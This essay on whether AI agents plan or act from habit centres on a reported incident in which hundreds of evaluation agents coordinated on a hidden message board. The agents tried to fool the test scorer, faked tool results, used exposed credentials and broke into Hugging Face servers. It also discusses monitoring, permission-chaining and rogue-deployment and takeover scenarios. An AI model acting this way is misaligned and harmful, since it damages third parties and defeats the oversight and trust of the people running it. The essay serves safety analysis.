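An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 began by searching the package service for code or other information that might help with its task. It discovered that it could create entries there and made a few to see what this allowed. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed other agents using the service and realized that entry names could carry messages. Late on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas.

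Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that founded this message board didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. It also seems not to have understood its own part in what followed, because it took the messages as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

Less than an hour after the first message, another agent suggested a way to work out any task's flag without attacking the target. A third agent confirmed that the method gave the right flag for its own task. The agents could now have submitted correct answers to every task, including the impossible ones. But their instructions said that any method other than the intended one would fail, and they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained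 another way.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer they wrongly expected. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in its transcript.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It aimed to make a flag look as if an agent had obtained it properly, and to remove evidence that an agent had seen the flag earlier. It assigned other agents to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of agents' actions, and interfere with the grading. While it was active, it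 sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board.

The move towards Hugging Face began on the morning of 9 July, when the founder found a restricted dataset there that contained another AI model's attempts at a similar test. To get access, it asked whether anyone on the board had Hugging Face credentials. About a day later, agent 38148c found working credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them. For the rest of 10 July, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. They received access to a few and got no reply about others, and Hugging Face sometimes rejected them as bots.

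Early on 11 July, the agent 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server release private data. Another agent reproduced this and shared the method, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

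Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

The attack had mostly died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. A week later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they had imagined.

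### The agents' stated reasons

METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new participants. Most expressed several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
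| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR and Redwood told *Fortune* that the agents could already produce the flag for any task, so stealing answers would have gained them little (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

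By METR's count, nearly all the agents mentioned both reasons, which suggests how both accounts could come from the same transcripts. When METR's AI agents picked one main reason for each participant, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR says the two reasons are often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want the record of a successful attempt to copy the solution or to learn what the scorer accepts.

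Many agents couldn't say how the attack would help. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's coordinators, hoped to find old records of its exact task, but it also reasoned that it had a large budget and could help others. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. METR describes one agent that refused to take part, and another that continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a dataset from a system the agents had broken into. It asked the board first and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR searched all the transcripts and found that between three and six agents thought about alerting a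 human, but none did so.

The agents also tried to evade security checks, but METR calls these attempts "fairly myopic" because the agents mostly dealt with a check when it blocked their next move. They rarely wrote about hiding from people. This is consistent with agents responding to each obstacle separately, since a long-term effort to avoid discovery should have led them to think about human investigators much sooner.

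METR's evidence has serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators can't rule out that it misled them, and they didn't have time to check the table of reasons carefully.

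Agents also faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, but all the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and the investigators had no access to the internal model. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### How far ahead the agents looked

For several turning points, METR's account indicates what the agent wanted at the time.

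| What an agent did | What it apparently wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Created test entries in the package service | Code or information for its own task | It later used such entries to send messages |
| Asked other agents for ideas | Help with an impossible task | About 1,200 agents came to use the board |
| Asked for Hugging Face credentials | Access to one restricted dataset | Another agent found working credentials |
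| Made a server release private data | Restricted data, probably for clues about the scorer | Hundreds of agents joined the attack |
| Joined the attack | Clues, solutions or useful access | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems |

In every row the agent had a purpose, and in most it probably had a short plan. But nothing in either report suggests that an agent in one row foresaw what happened in the row below. In particular, there is no sign that the agent that founded the board intended an attack on Hugging Face when it asked for help. We can't be sure, because an agent may have a plan that it never writes down, and METR could publish only a small part of the reasoning it saw.

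The coordinator came closest to having an overall plan. It had explicit aims, several ways of achieving them and a division of labour, all directed at fooling the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face was a side project for the coordinator. Once the attack was under way, the coordinator assigned agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets, although it thought this unlikely. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest.

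The imagined scorer is also strong evidence against a purely reactive explanation. In the database example, each habit responded to something that had already happened, such as a refused write. The scorer, however, had not yet rejected any flags. The agents predicted from a paper and their instructions that it probably would, and changed their behaviour to prevent this. They would have done better to react only to what had blocked them, since their flags would have passed.

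Habit may have contributed more to the choice of Hugging Face. On 13 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file searched Hugging Face and tried to find the file with a credential that someone had exposed there. On 26 May, agents in another research run found six more exposed credentials there and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack. But the agents' behavior was similar enough that they may have learned to look on Hugging Face for missing material and to use whatever credentials they found. They may instead have worked this out each time, since Hugging Face is an obvious place to look for AI datasets.

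Some agents wanted access for general reasons, which is closer to a plan to gain power. Two-thirds of the 100 agents showed interest in infrastructure or credentials that others could share. In METR's paraphrase, one reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its community of peers. This resembles Bostrom's argument about why agents would acquire resources, applied to a group of agents taking a test.

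The agents were much less protective of their own runs. Several took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results might help the others. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to finish early for such an experiment after others urged it, reasoning that its chances were already close to zero. If each agent had been trying to gain power for itself, it should have valued its remaining time more, though a poisoned agent believed it had little to gain from that time.

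### A chain across many agents

In the Hugging Face attack, different agents took different steps, whereas in a chain within one run the same agent has to get past every obstacle. One agent asked for credentials, 38148c found them and made the server release data, and JAN183411 gained control of a server. Each started from what the others had posted on the board. The chain could also continue after an agent's run ended, as it did when the founder gave its notes to an agent with more time.

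Agents are much more likely to get past a series of obstacles if they share their successes. Suppose a chain has three hard obstacles and an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each. One agent working alone gets past all three once in a million attempts. If 700 agents try each obstacle and share every success, the chance that at least one gets past a given obstacle is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%, and the chance for all three is about 99.7%. This assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently, which copies of the same model don't, so the real advantage is smaller.

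An agent that joined late also needed less foresight than one that started early. By the afternoon of 11 July, the board contained working methods, credentials and a list of jobs. METR found that newcomers often picked one of these jobs without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. A researcher at OpenAI suggested to the investigators that agents may have accepted assignments from strangers because the models had been trained to collaborate.

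One agent could therefore use many others to carry out a plan they did not share. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator, sometimes through several other agents. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts might see one agent doing a small job for another, with little sign of who had planned it or why.

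## How to tell a chain of habits from a represented plan

A transcript records what an agent did in the situations it met, but not what it would have done in others. If an agent takes 200 actions, any two policies that choose the same action in each of those 200 contexts produce the same trajectory, even if they differ in every other context. One policy might search for steps that lead to lasting access to a server, another might respond to each error message out of habit, and a third might act greedily on learned values. To tell such agents apart, we have to put them in situations where they would act differently, or look inside the model.

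### Tests that change the situation

The agent in the database example ended up with a server-wide role, a stored credential and a restart process. It may have reacted to each obstacle out of habit, planned how to finish the copy, or planned to gain power. Someone who can rerun the job on a test server could change it in five ways and compare the results with these predictions:

| Change to the job | Habits | Plan to finish the copy | Plan to gain power |
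|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all three obstacles | Acquires nothing | Acquires nothing | Still looks for a broad role |
| Refuse the broad role, but offer to load the protected table | May ask again or try another familiar response | Accepts the offer | Accepts the offer and looks for the role elsewhere |
| Let the role lapse after the copy unless the agent renews it | Usually lets it lapse | Lets it lapse | Renews it |
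| Offer an administrator's role on an unrelated server | Accepts if the offer resembles the usual fix for an obstacle | Ignores it | Accepts it |
| State in the server's manual that logins expire after an hour | Waits for the login to expire | Prepares for it | Prepares for it |

Removing the obstacles one at a time gives more information than removing them all at once. If the agent runs on habit, the stored credential should disappear when the login no longer expires, and the restart process should disappear when the server no longer limits long jobs. The match between obstacles and behaviors won't be perfect, because the agent used its broad role to create the credential, and it might never get that role without a refused write.

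The results of blocking a route are harder to interpret. An agent that finds another way may have a plan, or it may just have several habits for the same obstacle. We need to check what the routes it tries have in common. If they all lead to a finished copy, and the agent takes one that brings no extra access just as readily, the access was only a means. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests agents that work with large collections of tools, suits this test because it blocks some of the tools that could solve a task but always leaves at least one solution open. A blocked tool may return an error or a wrong value that looks normal. The wrong value is particularly useful because there is no error message to trigger a habit.

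If the agent keeps its access after the copy, that is only weak evidence of a plan, since it may have no habit of handing anything back. It is stronger evidence if the agent actively tries to keep the access. The tester should put the expiry date in the account settings, not in a warning, because a warning could trigger the habit the agent learned for expired logins.

Agents sometimes pick up things they don't need, even without a plan to gain power. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B walk through a grid to a goal. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

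A single accepted offer is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an agent running on habit accepts a useless role in 20% of runs, and an agent with a power plan accepts it in 90%. If we start by assuming that one agent in a hundred has a power plan, one acceptance raises the probability that this agent has one to about 4%. Three acceptances in three runs raise it to 48%. In practice we don't know these rates, so we would first have to measure how often agents accept other useless things.

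The first four tests mostly separate a power plan from the other two explanations. The fifth separates habit from planning of either kind, because the agent has to prepare for something that hasn't happened yet. The agents in the Hugging Face attack prepared in this way when they tried to fool a scorer that had never rejected anything. But an agent might store a credential at the start of every long job out of habit, so the tester should also give the agent a manual in which logins last all night and see whether it stops preparing.

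Arghal and colleagues point out two general weaknesses of behavioural tests. An agent may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to reach it. An agent with a bad goal may also behave well when that is useful, for example because it suspects it is being tested.

### What the reasoning text can prove

If an agent writes a plan and then carries it out, we have good evidence of a represented plan. The evidence is stronger if editing the plan changes what the agent does.

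In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how long a written plan affects an agent's internal activations. They asked agents in a text-based household game to write a step-by-step plan early in each task. They then replayed the same actions and observations with and without the planning request and the plan, and compared the model's activations before each action. On a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction, the average difference for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

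This doesn't show that the agent dropped its plan after one action, because its later reasoning often restated parts of the plan, and those parts stayed in the replay after the researchers removed the original. The two histories also differed in length. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time. The method can show that an old plan still affects a model's computation, but a small effect doesn't show that the agent is now acting from habit.

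The absence of a plan from the reasoning text proves even less. A model can settle on a conclusion before it writes the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers and the models often wrote justifications for those answers. An agent could likewise decide to get a broad role and then mention only the refused write in its reasoning. It could also encode a short plan in its activations and never put it into words. And when a company encrypts part of the reasoning, as OpenAI does with Codex, outsiders can't tell whether that part contains a plan.

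### Finding the sentence where a model commits

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) developed a way to find where in its reasoning a model commits to deception. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deception would help them, such as selling a car with hidden defects or bluffing in a card game, but never told the models to deceive. They knew the facts hidden from the other party in each situation, so they could label the outcomes mechanically.

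They cut a model's reasoning after sentence k, had the model continue from there 50 times, and calculated p(k), the share of continuations that ended in deception. They then looked for jumps in

Δₖ = p(k) − p(k − 1).

If 10% of continuations from sentence 11 are deceptive and 60% of those from sentence 12 are, the rise, Δ₁₂, is 0.5. Merrill and Srivastava count a rise of more than 0.3 as a commitment. With 50 continuations at each point, the standard error of the difference is at most √(2 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.1, so chance would rarely produce a rise above 0.3 at any given sentence.

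The share of deceptive traces with a jump of this size ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the first jump came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the remaining traces, the researchers found no single sentence that caused a jump this large.

People could often recognize the commitment. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 79% when the excerpt included it. But the wording varied greatly between situations. A classifier trained on the words in four situations scored at or slightly above chance in the fifth. A classifier that used the model's attention and activations ranked a commitment sentence above another sentence 70% to 76% of the time.

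Merrill and Srivastava suggest that their method could also cover unsafe plans and tool use, though they haven't tested this. In the database example, we could try to find when a plan began by counting the continuations in which the agent stores a server-wide credential. But an agent running on habit would probably store one in most continuations from the very beginning, before any plan existed, because the server would reject the same write and end the same login each time.

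We would therefore have to run the continuations on a server where the login never expires. Suppose the agent then stores a credential in 2% of continuations from any of its first 39 steps, but in 70% of those from step 40. If step 40 is a sentence of the agent's own reasoning, a plan probably began there. If it is a tool result, the result may have triggered another habit. If the share instead stays near 2% at every step, storing the credential depends on the login expiring, as we would expect from a habit.

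This would take a lot of computing time. Merrill and Srivastava searched for the largest jumps and tested only 14 or 15 points in each trace, but they still needed more than 700 continuations per trace. For an agent, each continuation might last hours and need its own restored copy of the server.

### Plans inside networks

A more direct approach is to look for the plan in the network's activations. Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

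In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela. They ran it without the program's usual search on about 22,500 puzzles that a weaker network couldn't solve. Their probe predicted the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

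They then altered the activations for the square where that future move would end. In one layer, this lowered the probability of the right first move, on average, from, say, 50% to 13%. Changes to most other squares had much less effect. The network was therefore using information about a move two turns ahead to choose its current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. He also found that the network represented alternative lines of play. When he disrupted one, it often switched to the other.

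But a network can work out a good plan and not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the right move but the network output a different one. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but a learned preference for safer play in the final layers overrode the plan. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An AI agent might similarly work out which narrow permission it needs and still ask for the broadest role.

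*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports longer plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner or explicit model of the game. For each square, a probe could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions often formed complete routes to the end of the level. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

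To check whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and changed its activations to represent the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore produce a represented plan, so even if nobody built a planner into an agent, we can't assume that it runs on habit.

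The best-known example of a represented plan in a language model is rhyming. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes for the end of a line before it began writing that line. When they suppressed one rhyme and inserted another just before the line began, the model ended the line differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect.

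Other models don't always use what they encode. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from the activations of models in three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, counted a model as planning only if the planned word shaped the words before it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" comes next. This ability grew with size in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models' activations during written reasoning. Even in models trained on the tasks, a probe's top five guesses usually included the right token only up to two tokens ahead, except in tasks with a very regular structure.

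Evidence about agents is more limited. Arghal and colleagues could decode plans of several moves from their grid-walking agent. Before the agent reasoned, its activations contained more information about later moves, and afterwards they mainly reflected the next move. *REVEAL* (2026) mentions other recent work that decodes how an agent's tool calls depend on one another, or predicts from its internal states whether a run will fail.

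None of these experiments found a hidden plan covering hours of work on a server. The Sokoban agent planned to the end of its task, but on a board of only 64 squares, all of which it could see. A language-model agent starts each query from its history, so to follow a long unwritten plan, it would have to work out much the same plan again each time. It could do this, but the need to do so makes a long unwritten plan less likely than a short one.

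### Whether reliable steering is a kind of wanting

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, regardless of what happens inside the AI. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples, but Soares thinks we might if it threw out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

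Soares argues that this kind of wanting is more or less the same thing as success at long tasks, because long tasks are full of surprises and an agent that switched to a new target after each one would rarely finish. Agents should therefore show more of this wanting as they get better at long tasks, and what they want may not be what their developers trained them for. Soares worries that an agent good enough at removing obstacles would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

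By this standard, Nilsson's robots wanted to build their structures, since they started again whenever one came apart, even though they didn't work out future steps. The database agent also wanted to finish the copy. This standard is reasonable for the company that owns the server, because an agent that gets past every obstacle causes much the same problem whether it acts by habit or by planning.

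The objection is that the definition leaves out differences we need to predict what an agent will do. The CoinRun agent, for example, seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it. Similarly, two database agents might have finished every copy so far, but one could fail at the first obstacle unlike those in its training while the other finds a way around it.

Soares could reply that his definition already requires success from many starting points, including levels where the coin is elsewhere. That is fair, but nobody can test every starting point. To predict whether the agent would succeed from the untested ones, we need to know how it chooses its actions.

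It also matters which outcome the agent wants. The database agent can want to finish the copy, in Soares's sense, without wanting the access it gains while copying. To show that it wants the access too, we would have to see it continue to get or keep access when the copy doesn't require it.

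## How far a chain without a plan could go against resistance

The agent in the database example has no opponent. The server rejects some requests, but always in the same way, and nobody is watching and changing the rules. An agent that does serious damage will usually attract attention. People then revoke its credentials, stop its processes and search for anything it left behind, and they learn from what it tries next.

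### What a takeover attempt requires

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans. In a later essay, he adds the condition that the agent must prefer seeking power to its best alternative. He says this depends on how satisfied the agent is with the alternative, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes the actions needed to get that power, and how much it dislikes trying and failing.

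His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She would have to lie, steal and then live on the run, and she thinks her chance of success is about 50%. Suppose that keeping her job is worth 1 to her, the money is worth 10, the lying and stealing cost her 3, and failure costs her 8. With a chance of success p, she does better by stealing only if

7p − 8(1 − p) > 1,

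which means p must be above 60%. At 50%, she keeps her job.

Carlsmith also assumes that a system counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses its plan partly because it predicts the plan will help it take over. By this definition, a chain of habits is never a takeover attempt, however much power it produces. But he notes that a takeover could begin with AI systems that want only a little more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. He expects such systems to aim at takeover directly at some point.

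An agent that acts from habit doesn't compare its options in this way, so the risk of failure doesn't deter it, but it also doesn't wait for better odds. If people have a 20% chance of noticing each overstep, the agent has about an 11% chance of getting through ten oversteps unnoticed (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A planner that waited for moments when the risk was 1% would have about a 90% chance of doing the same.

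### Where habits fall short

Gaining power against opposition often means giving something up first. Suppose an administrator reviews all broad roles every Friday. A planner could hand its role back on Thursday, pass the review and ask for the role again on Monday. Habit can also lead an agent to accept a loss now, as in the three-move example, but only if that kind of loss led to reward in training. An agent that acts on habit and rarely encountered such reviews in training will still have the role on Friday and lose it.

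Hiding is difficult for a similar reason, because the agent has to act before anyone looks. In the Hugging Face attack, agents mostly dealt with checks already in their way. One, for example, gave a harmful code change an innocent-looking description. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents didn't seem to think even one or two steps ahead about what people would do. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's account, agents based on a different model gained administrator access to the computers they were running on. They were so conspicuous afterwards that OpenAI's security staff noticed and quickly shut them down.

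An agent may also fail to recognize that it has an opponent. METR describes what some agents did when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. One decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another considered creating a new credential to replace an expired one, but also waited. A third posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked and that this line of work was dead. Waiting is a sensible response to an overloaded server but doesn't help against a company that has locked the agent out. Most of the coordinators had already stopped running, so we don't know how the whole group would have responded.

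Even an agent with many habits can run out of ones that work. If it knows five ways to reach the internet and a defender closes each one after its first use, it gets online five times. To get online a sixth time, it has to find a way it didn't learn in training.

### Why resistance may not be enough

Access that an agent gained for a short task can be hard to remove later. Hugging Face's technical report, which Dwarkesh Patel quotes in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, describes a group of processes that restarted themselves across 11 machines. Deleting them one by one would not have stopped them, and the company had to erase and rebuild one of its core clusters. The agents may well have planned this, but the restart process in the database example would persist in the same way without a plan.

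An agent that only wants to avoid interruptions this week can therefore end up with power that lasts for years. Unlike an agent with long-term ambitions, it wouldn't set up something that gave it power only ten years later.

Resistance can also trigger more of the behaviour it is meant to stop, because a revoked credential is one more obstacle. Let r be the average number of new footholds that agents gain each time people remove one. People then have to carry out an average of 1/(1 − r) removals for each original foothold, as long as r is below 1:

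| New footholds per removal (r) | Average number of removals needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No finite average |

A single agent with a few habits probably has a low r, since many of its workarounds will fail. Hundreds of agents that share every success could have a much higher r, and later agents can continue their work. The agents that OpenAI shut down on 19 July had found the earlier agents' message board and continued the projects on it. They managed to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do.

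### Patterns that spread because they succeed

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways of losing control that don't begin with a sudden attack. In one, society increasingly relies on systems that learn by trial and error to improve whatever people can measure. A system meant to reduce crime, for example, might learn to reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct such problems for a while, but eventually the corrections become too complicated for them to work out. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

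In this story, people keep handing over decisions to AI systems because the measured results look good, and they don't foresee where this leads. No system has to want power or defeat anyone. But the story is about a whole society over many years, so it doesn't show what one agent could do in one long run.

Christiano's other story is about patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If such patterns appear, they tend to spread unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. He mostly has in mind AI systems that understand the world well and behave well in training because this brings them influence. Those systems would be planning, but a pattern can also spread without foresight, as drug resistance does in bacteria.

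Suppose 1% of agents habitually keep spare access and the rest hand it back. The keepers finish slightly more jobs, so the ratio of keepers to other agents grows by 5% with each round of training or copying. Keepers make up 57% of all agents after 100 rounds and over 99% after 200.

Suppose people catch and remove 10% of the keepers in each round. The keepers' relative growth falls to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so they gradually disappear. But if some of them are harder to notice and people catch only 2% of those, that group still grows by about 3% per round (1.05 × 0.98 ≈ 1.03). Selection can therefore produce agents that are good at going unnoticed, even if none of them thinks about hiding. Christiano similarly argues that if people reward systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence.

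This partly answers the sceptical argument about hiding, but selection needs many rounds, and a defender can change tactics after a single round. Christiano also gives a reason for reassurance, which is that developers improve their systems gradually and so may get ones that do roughly the right thing before any are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

He expects the final loss of control to come during a crisis, such as a war or a major cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together. Shared habits could cause systems to fail together without any coordination. If 1,000 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given hour, about ten fail every hour, and people can deal with them. If all of them have the same flaw, they may run perfectly for 99 hours and then all fail in the hundredth.

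### Whether agents can sacrifice themselves without a plan

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident risked their own tasks for others, which seems to contradict the claim that agents struggle to accept a present loss. But the risk often looked small to them, because recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and many volunteers thought they had already failed. They were wrong about the scorer, so some of them may have given up a passing score.

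The agents' reasoning suggests that they weighed costs and benefits. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its task, but later asked for two more hours to work on the task. A coordinator replied that KAM1196A had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote, "Gut says don't throw away remaining budget", but decided that fairness and the benefit to the others mattered more.

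Another agent, 49903, invented a way for agents to send information about the scorer to the board after their runs had ended. When its turn came to test a more ambitious version, it estimated that the test had more than a 10% chance of ruining its submission and would be useful in less than 5% of cases. It deleted the test minutes before submitting. A simple habit of volunteering wouldn't depend on such estimates.

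However, investigators are more likely to notice a sacrifice if the agent writes about it, so they may have missed agents that volunteered without thinking. KAM1196A had earlier written that it should obey the collective, which sounds more like a habit. Patel suggests that OpenAI may have rewarded agents during training for a group's success, which could produce such a habit. An agent with this habit could sacrifice itself for another agent's plan without making its own.

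These cases therefore show that current agents can make sacrifices, but they are weak evidence that habit alone is enough to produce them. A better test would be to ask agents to take part in clearly worthless experiments. An agent that weighs its sacrifice against the benefits should refuse, while one that cooperates from habit might still agree.

### Cotra's assessment and the replies

In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating of six months earlier. Earlier agents had typically edited a test or looked up an answer, which took minutes or at most hours, while these agents pursued projects over several days. She was also struck by their sacrifices for one another and their interest in resources useful for many purposes.

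She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs inside an AI company without anyone knowing. The group could recruit newer models and interfere with the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the development of future systems. By then, governments might depend on those systems too.

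Cotra finds it comforting that the agents paid so little attention to people, but she doesn't expect this to last. The same models can give relationship advice, so they understand people well enough. She thinks that if the paper describing ExploitGym had said people would check the results, the agents would probably have worked as hard to fool those people as they did to fool the scorer.

One reader asked how a takeover could happen so soon, because they thought most of the means they listed, including a robot coup, a biological weapon and advanced nanotechnology, would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's forecast covered only the first step, the rogue deployment. That reading is fair, but it means that "more than 50%" is a better measure of how far the agents' motives and cooperation have developed than of how close they are to holding power.

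A more basic objection is that "rogue" may be the wrong word for what happened. The agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and sending messages, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all helped them do it. If so, more persistence alone wouldn't make them keep a deployment running for its own sake. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra answers that the deployment could begin as a way to cheat on impossible tasks and then become self-perpetuating. This is possible, but nothing in the incident went that far.

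Patel accepts most of Cotra's story but thinks AI systems may not begin to improve themselves at full speed until the 2030s. Cotra agrees that more time would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but thinks a well-hidden one might wait.

Her scenario is mostly about agents that plan. To stay hidden from a company looking for them, the agents would have to predict what people will check, and habits are weakest at that kind of prediction.

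### Harms ranked by the foresight they need

| Kind of harm | Foresight the AI needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data, or access left behind after a job | None | A single habit can cause it |
| Many systems failing at once | None | Copies with the same habit respond to the same event |
| Gradual loss of human control through misleading measures | Little or none | People keep relying on systems whose measured results look good |
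| A break-in at another organization | A few steps at a time | Each success gives agents something new to use |
| Access that returns after people remove it | A few steps, or many rounds of selection | Each removal can trigger a workaround |
| A deployment hidden from people who are looking for it | Many steps | Agents must predict what people will check |
| A takeover against organized opposition | A long plan that agents keep revising | Agents must accept losses, wait and respond to new defences |

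This order is an untested judgement based on the arguments above, and it doesn't rank the outcomes by severity. Gradual loss of control is near the top because it needs so little foresight from the AI, but in Christiano's account it could be as permanent as a takeover.

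## What interrupts a chain

The engineer in the database example approved a broad role and never saw what the agent later built with it. A more careful engineer would have granted a narrower role. But even careful approval can fail if people review each request in isolation.

### Three reasonable requests

Suppose an agent maintains the prices in an online shop. Over a week it asks for three permissions:

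- to read the customer table, so it can see which currencies customers use;
- to edit a script that runs every night under the agent's account, so it can correct a rounding error;
- to let that script contact outside servers, so it can fetch exchange rates.

Each request has a good reason, and a different person may approve each one. Together, the approvals let the agent send every customer's details out of the company each night. Nobody was asked to approve this combined result, and anyone asked would have refused.

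We can't single out one of the three permissions as the mistake, because removing any of them removes the danger. A reviewer could check for dangerous combinations, but giving a tenth permission to an agent that already has nine creates 36 new combinations of three. The reviewer would also have to know about permissions that other people granted weeks ago.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applied nine measures of single steps, such as how uncertain a model is about each token, to trajectories of "living off the land" attacks, which rely on ordinary tools already on a system. The measures could flag odd actions, but they couldn't by themselves establish whether the agent was still doing the task the user had authorized. The paper proposes a monitor that continually compares the run so far with the authorized task.

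Chetan Arora, a software security specialist at Monash University, also says in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that as an agent gets more tools, its powers can grow without anyone reassessing them. If an agent is denied access and tries another way, he would treat that as a warning sign. One of OpenAI's agents did this while collecting public data on medical spending and ended up accessing an Australian Medicare website.

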